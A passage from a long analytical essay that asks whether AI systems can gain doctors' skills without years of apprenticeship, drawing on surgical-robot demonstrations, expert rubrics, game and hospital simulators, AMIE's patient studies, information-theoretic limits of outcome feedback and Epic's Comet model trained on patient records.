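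General pretraining also helped here. Yee and colleagues replaced a standard image network with DINOv3, a general-purpose network that other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled images. The share of simulated runs in which the robot pushed dangerously against its entry port fell from 88% to 6%. A network pretrained on surgical images did not help. Practice on dead rabbits helped when the robot had only a quarter of the recordings from live animals, but made almost no difference when it had half or all of them.

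The robot had a network meant to recognise the stage of the operation from the camera image. With the camera used on the live rabbits, the network agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon pressed a key at each new stage. A resident using an unfamiliar camera might be clumsy at first, but would still know whether the appendix had been cut.

A robot that copies surgeons more closely on average isn't necessarily a better surgeon, because small differences from an expert's movements can matter a great deal at some moments and not at all at others. As Yee and colleagues allowed more of the image network to change during training, the robot's predicted movements came closer to those the surgeons had recorded, but the share of dangerous simulated runs rose from 6% to 69%.

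These experiments are strong evidence that manual skill can be transferred without an apprenticeship. A robot learned short surgical tasks from a few hours of recordings, and nobody could have taught it those tasks in words. But the tasks are far from a whole operation, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy.

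### Bedside judgement and unwritten rules

Collins's collective knowledge is the strongest candidate for something that can only be learned by taking part. Henry points out that even a written procedure for diagnosing a rash depends on it, because the procedure begins with a patient who thinks the rash is bad enough to see a doctor, and that threshold differs between cultures. He also describes a patient who was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than her previous one. She could recognise kindness, but Henry thinks nobody could write a formula that predicts which doctors patients will like.

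However, Henry's own research suggests that much of what goes unsaid in a consultation is merely relational. He and two colleagues filmed routine visits, then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they hadn't noticed at the time, and several patients recognised features of their own way of communicating for the first time. A recording and a few questions were enough to bring this knowledge out. But the method makes that result more likely, because it would miss anything people couldn't notice or put into words even while watching themselves.

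A hospital ward's unwritten rules are probably a similar mixture. For example, one senior doctor may want a call at any hour if a patient's blood pressure drops, while another expects the resident to deal with it first. Everyone may also know to act quickly when a particular nurse says she is "not happy" with a patient. Somebody could write these rules down in an afternoon, and a model could then read them at the start of each session. They stay unwritten because the staff already know them, or because putting them on paper would be awkward.

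It is harder to write down when to break a rule. A good resident may wake a doctor who hates being woken, because this patient is different, or may see that a family needs another day before anyone talks to them about ending treatment. Some of this bedside judgement is perceptual. A model might learn from video how ill a patient looks, if hospitals matched the video with what happened to the patient later. The rest depends on what the people involved would consider reasonable, similar to how Collins's baker judges whether a loaf is acceptable.

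Language models pose a difficulty for Collins's view. They have never lived in a community, but they have learned from an enormous written record of people advising, comforting and criticising one another. In the virtual psychiatric clinic described earlier, the best models were rated higher for empathy than the human experts, although the patients were simulated. Collins accepts that someone may one day explain collective knowledge, and he could reply that a model only reproduces a community's judgements and would become outdated as they changed. That would be a reason to keep the model in contact with people, but not to make it spend years as an apprentice.

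Turner (2013) also raises a philosophical objection in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that Collins confuses collective facts with merely social ones, because his evidence involves only interactions between people. If Turner is right, there may be nothing to learn beyond those interactions, and a learner who observed enough of them could in principle learn everything.

Observing enough of these skills would be difficult, because staff say things in a corridor that they wouldn't say on camera, and patients may refuse to be filmed. More importantly, residents learn many unwritten rules by breaking them and being corrected. A learner most needs corrections to its own mistakes, which recordings of other people don't provide. This is the best argument for some kind of apprenticeship, but it supports a period of supervised work in each new workplace much more than a decade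 of training. Whether a system can retain what it learns there is a separate question.

### Paying experts for demonstrations

AI laboratories collect unwritten skills on a large scale by buying worked examples and marking schemes (rubrics) from experts. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

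HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test its models, uses rubrics in medicine. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct points for recommending a dangerous dose. Another model checks each reply against the criteria. A laboratory can therefore grade millions of answers without asking a doctor about each one, and it can use the same kind of grading in reinforcement learning.

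Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares the industry to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to turn specialists' thinking into explicit rules. He notes that laboratories now collect examples of experts' reasoning and train models to imitate them. A demonstration can contain tacit skill that the expert is unable to describe, as the surgical recordings do. Rubrics suit relational knowledge best, because they contain only what the expert managed to put into words.

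Experts' written explanations can be wrong about how they do their work. Polanyi noted that someone can have the wrong idea of how they keep their balance and still ride a bicycle well. Similarly, a doctor who recognises heart failure at a glance may write a plausible chain of reasoning that had little to do with how they made the diagnosis. A model trained to produce such explanations might learn to sound like a doctor without learning what the doctor noticed. AI developers can reduce this risk by checking the model's conclusions against what was actually wrong with the patient, when that is known.

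When a laboratory buys demonstrations of judgement, it mostly still relies on apprenticeship, but the experts serve it instead of the machine. If the 262 physicians trained for ten years each, HealthBench draws on 2,620 years of medical training, and no laboratory could have bought the criteria if those doctors had never worked with patients. But the laboratory didn't have to pay for those years, and the physicians would have trained anyway. Once a model has learned from them, every copy has the skill, so one generation of human apprentices could teach any number of machines. Other companies may get the skill cheaply too, because Patel thinks competitors can extract much of this data by questioning a published model.

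That arrangement could weaken. As medicine changes, laboratories will need new demonstrations from doctors who know the new treatments. If hospitals give interns' work to AI systems, as Grover fears, there may eventually be fewer doctors whose judgement is worth recording.

The gallbladder robot suggests that AI systems can learn narrow skills by a shorter route. A resident taught two assistants a small part of an operation, and the assistants supplied every demonstration the robot needed. They didn't need ten years of training to make those recordings, but someone with surgical training had to decide what they should do. Many of a doctor's tasks, including most of the paperwork, may be learnable in the same way.

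Demonstrations are also limited to situations that someone can produce. Experts usually do things properly, so a learner that copies them may never see how to recover from its own mistakes. Hansen and colleagues addressed this by recording about 5,155 demonstrations in which the assistants deliberately began with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected it. They could do this because the gallbladders were not in living animals. A surgeon cannot deliberately cut a patient's artery to show a robot how to stop the bleeding.

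## Practice in simulation

Practice in a simulator shows a learner its own mistakes, which recordings of other people's work don't. The learner acts, sees what follows and tries again without harming anyone. The fourth premise of the argument for long training is that simulated practice won't work well enough in medicine, because a simulated patient responds only as its designers or its data allow. In some games, however, simulated practice has entirely replaced human experience, and the reasons it worked show what a simulated hospital would need.

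### Games with known rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started from random moves and studied no human games. Before each move, it ran 800 short simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. After each game, DeepMind's training program adjusted the network so that its suggested moves came closer to those the simulations had favored, and its forecast came closer to the actual result. As the network improved, the simulations improved too, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

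AlphaZero's chess training took 9 hours and 44 million games. After 4 hours it was already stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and in a 100-game match the finished version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The Argentine chess masters mentioned earlier needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average. But a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. DeepMind fitted them into 9 hours by using 5,000 specialised processors at once, which together finished roughly 1,400 games a second.

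AlphaZero learned in far less calendar time than people do and needed no real cases, but it used thousands of times as much experience as any human master.

DeepMind could train the program in simulation because it gave the program the exact rules of chess, so the simulated games were the same as real ones. Nobody has exact rules for simulating a sick person. Each skill was also narrow, so DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

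### Learning the simulator

When nobody can write down the rules, a program can try to learn them from experience. The result is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from an action. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, use one to learn Atari video games from about two hours of real play each. It works like this:

1. The program plays the real game and stores each screen, the action it took and the points it won.
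2. One network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers, called a state.
3. A second network learns to predict the next state and the points won from the current state and an action. The training program checks these predictions, up to five steps ahead, against what really happened.
4. Before each real move, the program uses the predictions to explore 16 imagined continuations, and then chooses the move that seems best.
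5. Other networks learn to choose that move directly and to estimate how well the game will go from any state.
6. The program keeps returning to stored moments and searches them again with its improved networks, so the same two hours of play provide new lessons.

Step 6 does most of the multiplying. The benchmark allows 100,000 decisions in the real game. For each decision the program performs about one training update, which uses 256 stored moments, and each search explores 16 continuations. If every stored moment gets a fresh search, that makes 100,000 × 256 × 16, or about 410 million imagined steps. At the speed of the real game, two hours have turned into roughly 7,600 hours. (Many of these steps revisit the same moments, so they are less varied than 7,600 hours of real play would be.)

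The program judges a state by averaging the values of its imagined continuations. For a continuation of H steps, the value is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^H V(s_H)

Each r is a predicted number of points, V(s_H) is the estimated value of the state where the continuation stops, and γ is 0.997, which makes later points count slightly less. Every term is a prediction, so a bad world model gives bad values. Wang and colleagues prove that the possible error shrinks to zero as the model becomes perfect. The model is still very inaccurate early in training, so the program relies on the points it actually won for the first 40,000 updates.

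EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games. The human tester, like the program, had practised for about two hours. The program won some games by a wide margin, scoring 61,810 in Asterix against the tester's 8,503. But it scored only 100 in Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, and zero in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. It probably failed at Freeway because it never got the chicken across during its real play. If so, its world model included no points for crossing, and imagined practice could not have added them.

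Even this method would be hard to use in hospitals, because an untrained program has to act in the real world to collect its data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, avoid this problem with Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft without playing it during training. It learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, starting from recorded moments and predicting what would follow from its own actions. This practice favoured actions that turned out better than expected, but discouraged the agent from straying too far from human behaviour.

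The hardest test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts, each lasting an hour. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for an agent that imitated the recordings using one of Google's pretrained models. So a system that practices in a learned simulator can outperform one that only imitates, but Dreamer 4 still fell far short of the people it learned from. An earlier version of Dreamer learned by playing the actual game. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained this way found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed.

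| System | Real experience | Simulated experience | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | None, but it had the exact rules | 44 million games | Much less calendar time, much more total experience |
| EfficientZero V2 | About 2 hours per game | About 410 million imagined steps per game | Similar amount of real play with better scores in most games, but much more total experience |
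| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recordings | Practice inside its world model | More real experience and worse results, but no risky live practice |

None of the three learned from less total experience than a person does. Dreamer 4 did learn faster than earlier AI, since it did better than an OpenAI agent that learned from about 100 times as many hours of recordings.

In one smaller experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 with the players' actions included for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. On two measures of how accurately it predicted the results of actions, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions gives. Hospitals that want to train surgical robots might likewise need to record the surgeon's precise movements in only a small share of operations.

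In the other experiment, the model was trained on video with actions from Minecraft's ordinary landscape and video without actions from two strange regions of the game. It predicted the effects of actions in those regions about 80% as well as a model trained with all the actions. When the team also removed the video of those regions from training, the model predicted poorly there. A world model can therefore apply what it has learned about actions to a place it has seen only on video, but it needs that video to predict well there.

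### Repeatable tasks

Patel asks in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why AI models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. He answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of an unfinished program, but it can't send them all through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

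Laboratories can build replicas of websites, and Patel expects this to become much easier as AI gets better at programming. He sees no similar way to simulate starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. AI systems can only practice these in the real world, where nobody can rerun them a thousand times to find out which action made the difference.

A medical consultation with a real person can't be repeated under the same conditions, because a patient who has already answered one doctor's questions will tell the story differently to the next. A simulated patient can start afresh for every attempt, so a model can practise many consultations, provided that simulated patients talk and forget things as real ones do. A grader can check the diagnosis if the case has a known answer, but it is harder to check whether a frightened person understood the advice.

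Resuscitation suits simulation better. It lasts minutes, involves a fairly small set of actions and has an obvious goal, and hospital staff already practise it on mannequins. In the commercial simulator described earlier, Meincke and colleagues could run each emergency 60 times. But suppose 25% of real patients survive a certain emergency, and a different drug dose would raise this to 27%. A trial would need about 7,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A simulator could run that many cases in an afternoon, but it would only give a very precise estimate of the effect its designers had assumed for the dose.

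An AI can't get fast, repeated practice at ten years of diabetes care with real patients, because each patient lives through those years only once and some complications take most of the decade to appear. Simulation could remove the wait if the model of the patient were good enough, and such models exist for part of the problem. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator of blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, and in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin systems. The simulator uses measurements from real people to predict how blood sugar responds to food and insulin over hours and days, but it can't predict which patients will have stopped taking their tablets by year six.

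A medical simulator therefore has to do more than meet Patel's condition. A programmer can make almost any task repeatable by simulating it badly, but the simulated patient must also respond as a real one would, and that is harder to achieve.

### Simulated hospitals

*Agent Hospital* (Li et al., 2024), from Tsinghua University, is the best-known attempt to train an AI doctor entirely on simulated patients. Language models play all the patients, nurses and doctors. A simulated resident falls ill and goes to the hospital, where a doctor agent chooses examinations, makes a diagnosis and plans the treatment. A language model draws on a medical knowledge base to generate the symptoms, test results and course of the disease. Because the simulator assigns each patient's disease, the correct diagnosis is already on record and nobody has to label the case.

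The doctor agent learns in context, without any change to its weights. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), it keeps two stores. One holds validated cases as questions and answers, and the other holds general principles that the agent has drawn from its mistakes and that have passed a check. When a new patient arrives, a search program finds the most similar cases and principles and adds them to the agent's context.

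In the first version of the study, the doctor agent treated about ten thousand patients, which the team said might take a human doctor more than two years. By the rough estimate used earlier, a hospital resident would need about 16 years to see that many different people. The agent then scored 93.06% on the respiratory disease questions in MedQA, a question set modeled on the American licensing exams. In a later version, agents treated tens of thousands of patients and outperformed earlier medical agents on MedQA as a whole.

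*AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, describes this as validation against real-world datasets. MedQA consists of written questions that already lay out the relevant facts. The result shows that lessons from generated patients can help with questions from outside the simulator, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent has learned to treat people.

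*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) made the simulated patients harder to diagnose. One language model wrote 12,000 patient records from a knowledge base of 583 diseases and 467 pairs of diseases that can occur together, and another rated the records 4.4 out of 5 for medical consistency. A third played the patients, who didn't know their diagnosis and revealed information only when a doctor agent asked for it. The 38 doctor agents worked in 19 departments, consulted one another and reviewed each case afterwards against the correct answer.

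Over 22 batches of about 500 patients, the doctor agents' diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 11 patients. That took more cases than five residents would see in three years. The agents improved most at choosing tests. The share of their tests that were on the list for the case rose from 45% to 61%, while their score for treatment plans rose by only three points. Ordering fewer unnecessary tests is a useful skill, but if the lists reflect the habits of the language model that wrote the patient cases, the agents may partly have learned those habits.

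*MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether experience in a simulator helps with new patients and whether it lasts, which a rising score inside one simulator doesn't show. It turns 700 Chinese medical exam questions into simulated clinic visits. The doctor agent starts with a brief complaint and has ten actions for questioning the patient and ordering tests before it must commit to a diagnosis and plan. A second model scores the visit and writes short rules for next time, such as which test to request for a certain combination of symptoms. Before later decisions, the agent receives the three stored rules that best match the situation.

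Without this memory, the agent got 9.2% of diagnoses fully right on a series of 500 cases. On its third pass through the same series with its accumulated rules, it got 34.2% right, but it had already seen every case twice. On 200 new cases, accuracy was 26.0% without the memory and 29.5% with it, a gain of seven patients that wasn't statistically significant.

The memory shortened visits by about 0.9 actions out of 6.6. It also significantly raised a combined score that rises with good answers and falls with long visits and wasted tests. By the study's formula, shorter visits account for 0.018 of the 0.048-point rise in that score, or nearly 40%. A shorter visit is cheaper, but with a real patient it can also mean that the doctor didn't ask enough.

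The agent forgot very little, unsurprisingly, since its memory never deletes a rule. When Zhang retested earlier cases after the agent had learned from later ones, the average quality score fell by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several models also attempted 80 cases without any memory. Qwen-Turbo, the model behind the doctor agent, got 10% right, while the stronger GLM-5 got 37.5%. Replacing the model improved results far more than simulated experience did on new cases.

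*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that mostly covers medical imaging, calls self-improvement through practice an aspiration and not yet a solved capability. Results from simulated hospitals fit that description, since practice there has so far produced modest gains from very large numbers of patients.

### AMIE

Google's conversational system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has gone furthest from simulated practice to real patients. Tao Tu and colleagues described its training and its first large test in Nature in 2025. They had almost 100,000 transcripts of real consultations, but real transcripts are full of interruptions and recording errors, and they cover only the conditions that happened to come up. So the team also generated conversations:

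1. A language model wrote a scenario for a given condition, using web searches for typical symptoms, patients and treatments.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient and another played the doctor.
3. A further copy acted as critic and told the doctor how to improve, and the doctor then tried again with the same patient.
4. The team trained AMIE on the improved conversations, and the new version produced the next round.

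In each round, AMIE practised on 11,686 conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones.

The test used trained patient actors and 159 scenarios. Each actor held one text conversation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including several measures of empathy. This is a much better test than exam questions, since AMIE had to get the patient's history by talking with a person.

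The conditions favoured AMIE, though. Physicians rarely diagnose strangers by typing, whereas a language model works only in text, and actors with a prepared script know their symptoms better than most patients do. AMIE's advantage seems to have come from drawing better conclusions rather than from asking better questions, much as o1's did with the emergency department notes. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it worked from transcripts of the physicians' conversations as when it worked from its own, so the physicians had obtained the necessary information.

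Google later rebuilt AMIE on newer models and tested it on care that spans several visits. In a 2025 study with actors as patients, specialists judged its treatment plans in 100 scenarios at least as good as those of 21 primary care physicians. The visits followed written guidelines and a script, so a bad plan couldn't lead to a surprising result months later.

In 2026 Google's researchers reported a study with real patients. One hundred adults who had booked urgent appointments at an American academic medical centre chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A human supervisor watched every conversation and was ready to stop it, but never had to. The team checked the patients' records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%.

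Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own doctors in the overall quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. One would expect this difference because AMIE had never worked in a clinic, where a plan may depend on what the patient will agree to and what the hospital can arrange that week.

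The study was small and had no control group. There were no interventions in the 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot of patients in a busy clinic. The study is also weak evidence of how much simulated practice helped, because AMIE had also learned from real transcripts and the underlying models had improved greatly since the first test. Still, AMIE took useful histories from real patients without a residency, and the trial with members of the public had given good reason to doubt that it could. This counts against the strong form of the fourth premise, that nothing a system practises in simulation will carry over to the clinic.

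### The limit of a simulator built from text

The simulated patients in Agent Hospital, OpenHospital and AMIE's generated conversations all come from medical text, either directly or through a language model trained on it. This limits what a learner can discover by practising on them.

A simulator can teach the errors in the medical knowledge it is built from. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed those heartbeats. Many doctors therefore prescribed the drugs, and a simulator built from the textbooks of the time would have rewarded a learner for doing the same. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of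 the 743 taking the placebo. More practice in the simulator would only have made a learner more confident in the harmful treatment.

Information theory has an exact version of this argument, called the data processing inequality. Let P be the facts about patients, T the medical text and S everything that happens in a simulator built only from T. Then

I(P; S) ≤ I(P; T)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The simulator can't contain more information about patients than the text it came from.

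A program can learn a lot from practice in simulation even when the simulation adds no new information. AlphaZero's 44 million games contained no information about chess that wasn't already in the rules, yet they turned a program that moved at random into the best player in the world. The rules determine which moves win, so a program with enough computing power can work out good play from them. But no amount of computing could have worked out from what doctors had written about heart rhythms by 1985 whether encainide saved lives, because those writings didn't determine the answer.

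So simulated practice should help most where the knowledge exists but the system uses it badly. Many of the failures described earlier fit this description, including the orders that GPT-5.5 wrote in its notes but never placed and the follow-up questions that the chatbots in the British trial didn't ask. A simulator can repeat such cases thousands of times and score each attempt against the textbook answer, which is good enough for this purpose.

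Learning how patients talk is harder, because text contains only some of the necessary facts. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024), which trains simulated patients for medical education, acknowledges that they sometimes fall short of human actors, especially when a doctor asks something unexpected. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots did better with simulated users than with real people. A doctor agent that practises on patients who answer every question clearly may learn to ask too few questions. Developers could fix some of this by basing the simulated patients on recorded consultations, but then the improvement would come from real patients. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) states that "success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity."

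Patel suggests that AI systems could take in new information by what he calls dreaming. A system would build a simulation of what it had encountered at work, practice in it and store the result in its weights. He considers this much more speculative than learning a game, because the world is much harder to simulate.

Someone could train a world model on the millions of patient records that hospitals already hold, as Hafner and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of Minecraft, and let an AI doctor practise inside it. Such a model could pick up patterns that nobody has written about. But a doctor may choose a treatment because the patient looks ill in a way that nobody records, whereas a Minecraft player's reasons for acting are mostly visible on the screen.

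Training on hospital records can teach a model the wrong lesson. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a program trained on the records of pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. More of the patients with asthma survived because hospitals treated their pneumonia as an emergency and often sent them straight to intensive care. An AI doctor practising in a world model built from those records might learn to send asthmatic patients home. The records couldn't show what would then happen to them, because the hospitals had never tried it.

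## Feedback from patients that arrives slowly

Finding out what an untried treatment does requires treating real patients and waiting for the results. The fifth premise of the argument for long training is that no computer can shorten this wait. That is true for some results, since testing whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years. But doctors also get a lot of feedback much sooner, and it isn't obvious how much of their skill comes from the slow kind.

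### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose 10% of patients with an illness die on one treatment and 8% die on another. The better treatment saves two patients in 100, which would be a major advance for a common illness. But a doctor who switches to it will hardly notice the difference. Of the next 100 patients, about 90 would have survived on the old treatment too, about 8 will die despite the new one, and the doctor can't tell which two survivors the switch saved.

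The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group to detect such a difference is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. So

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

or about 6,400 patients in all. By the earlier estimate, a resident meets about 1,900 different people in three years. If every one of them had this illness, a single doctor would need about ten years to see enough patients. If one in 20 had it, the doctor would need about 200 years.

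A large group of hospitals could enrol 6,400 patients in a few months, but if the outcome is five-year survival, the result still comes five years later. The formula also assumes that the two groups differ only in the treatment. On an ordinary ward, a patient who dies in the third week has been through dozens of drugs, tests and decisions by several people, and no one can tell from the death which of them mattered.

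Other feedback is faster and more informative. A blood pressure drug shows its effect within weeks, and every patient's reading adds information, whereas most patients in a mortality study survive and so add little. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points and the typical spread between patients is 16, about 63 patients in each group are enough to detect the effect. But the quick measurement may be a poor guide to what happens later, as it was with the heart drugs described earlier.

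### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates how little an AI model can learn from results that come only at the end of a long task. He compares the information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

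In pretraining, a model predicts which of 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens comes next, so each right answer can supply at most about 16 bits of information. Text becomes fairly predictable as training goes on, and Ord puts the realistic figure at about 3 bits per token. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens and that its weights can store about 30 trillion bits, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

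In reinforcement learning, a single mark of right or wrong for a whole attempt supplies at most one bit of information. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each competition maths problem, so they could learn less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a model needs a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. He concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining does. Turing made a similar point about teaching only by rewards and punishments.

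An attempt provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of success is p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the example of the two treatments, about 9% of patients die overall, so learning whether one patient survived gives 0.44 bits of information. Nearly all of that is about the patient's luck and underlying health. If half the patients get each treatment, only about 0.0009 bits are about the difference between the treatments, so it takes over 1,000 patients to get one bit about which treatment to choose.

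Ord warns against relying too heavily on these numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the text contains. A grader can also give partial marks, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Some bits are also far more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether an attempt succeeded and hardly ever helps to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

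Reinforcement learning has also worked very well in practice. Ord's best guess is that it teaches a narrow skill in depth but carries over poorly to other skills. If he is right, a model trained on the outcomes of heart failure might become excellent at treating it but learn little about kidneys. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* adds some evidence from OpenAI's benchmark results, where it typically took 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation on each question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data behind this comparison is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

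These figures measure computation. A laboratory can buy more of that, but it can't buy more data on how patients fared five years after treatment unless someone has already recorded it.

### The speed limit argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the need for real experience slows AI in every field where mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which a better system gathers better experience, which improves the system further. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much the driving could expand from one round to the next.

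Suppose regulators let an AI system treat 100 patients in its first round, then ten times as many in each round as in the one before, as long as the results are good. The fifth round would include a million patients. It would end after two and a half years if each round's results took six months, but after 25 years if they took five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons why the loop can't simply run in parallel everywhere. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a system may have to go through the loop separately in each one. Privacy rules may prevent hospitals from sharing what their systems learn. And to go beyond existing knowledge, AI would have to experiment on people. They think societies probably won't let developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

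The example of self-driving cars probably overstates the delay. For part of those two decades, engineers lacked good enough neural networks, and more driving wouldn't have fixed that. Feedback also comes faster once a system has proved fairly safe, as Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter suggest. Unlike a car crash, though, a stroke may come years after the decision that caused it, which makes medicine harder in this respect.

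In a later conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan agreed that truly convincing simulations, or skills that carried over well from games to open-ended tasks, would be evidence against a speed limit on AI progress. AMIE's results with real patients are modest evidence of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the core of their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they maintain that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design, but they accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor,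 Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now start from such bottlenecks and ask whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps with more of it done on computers.

In lecture slides, Narayanan summed up the position as "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." But most of what has happened to patients is in hospital records, not on the internet, and AI systems have only begun to learn from those records.

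### Outcomes that hospitals have already recorded

The best reply to the fifth premise is that the long-term outcomes of treatment have already happened for millions of people. Someone who started a diabetes drug in 2015 has had more than a decade to develop complications or avoid them. An AI system can learn from all those years of patient records at once, whereas no doctor could read even a small fraction of them.

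*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt so far. Epic, an American company that makes software for hospital records, used data on 118 million adults from January 2012 to April 2025 to develop a family of models called Comet. The team kept a random tenth of the patients for testing and trained the models on the other 106 million or so, as many patients as 57,000 medical residents would meet in three years.

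Comet is a language model for medical events. Epic converted each patient's record into a sequence of tokens for visits, diagnoses, test results, drug orders, procedures and the passage of time, and trained the model to predict the next token. To estimate a patient's risk, Comet reads the patient's history and generates dozens of possible futures, one event at a time. If 12 of 60 futures include a stroke, the estimated risk of stroke is 20%.

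This partly avoids the one-bit problem, because the model learns from every event and not only from the final result. The average record has about 1,280 tokens, but many of them carry information about hospital routine, such as which blood tests doctors tend to order together. Ord's warning about the value of information applies to these tokens.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against models trained specially for each one. The largest version matched or beat the specialised models on most tasks, but the results were uneven:

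- It scored 0.770 at predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who came back than to one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.
- It did better on four of five tasks that involved a sudden worsening of a chronic illness, such as an asthma attack.
- It did worse at predicting every heart attack, stroke or similar diagnosis in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.
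- It did better on only one of six tasks that involved a first diagnosis in the general population, although it won all six on another measure that suits rare events.

The method may partly explain the trouble with rare diseases. With 60 futures, the smallest nonzero risk that Comet can estimate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and each of the six diseases appeared in fewer than 1.5% of patients. Generating more futures should help, but would take more computation.

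Comet was tested only against the specialised models, so the study doesn't show whether it predicts better than doctors do. The test patients also came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients. The pneumonia networks mentioned earlier did well under similar conditions but worse at other hospitals.

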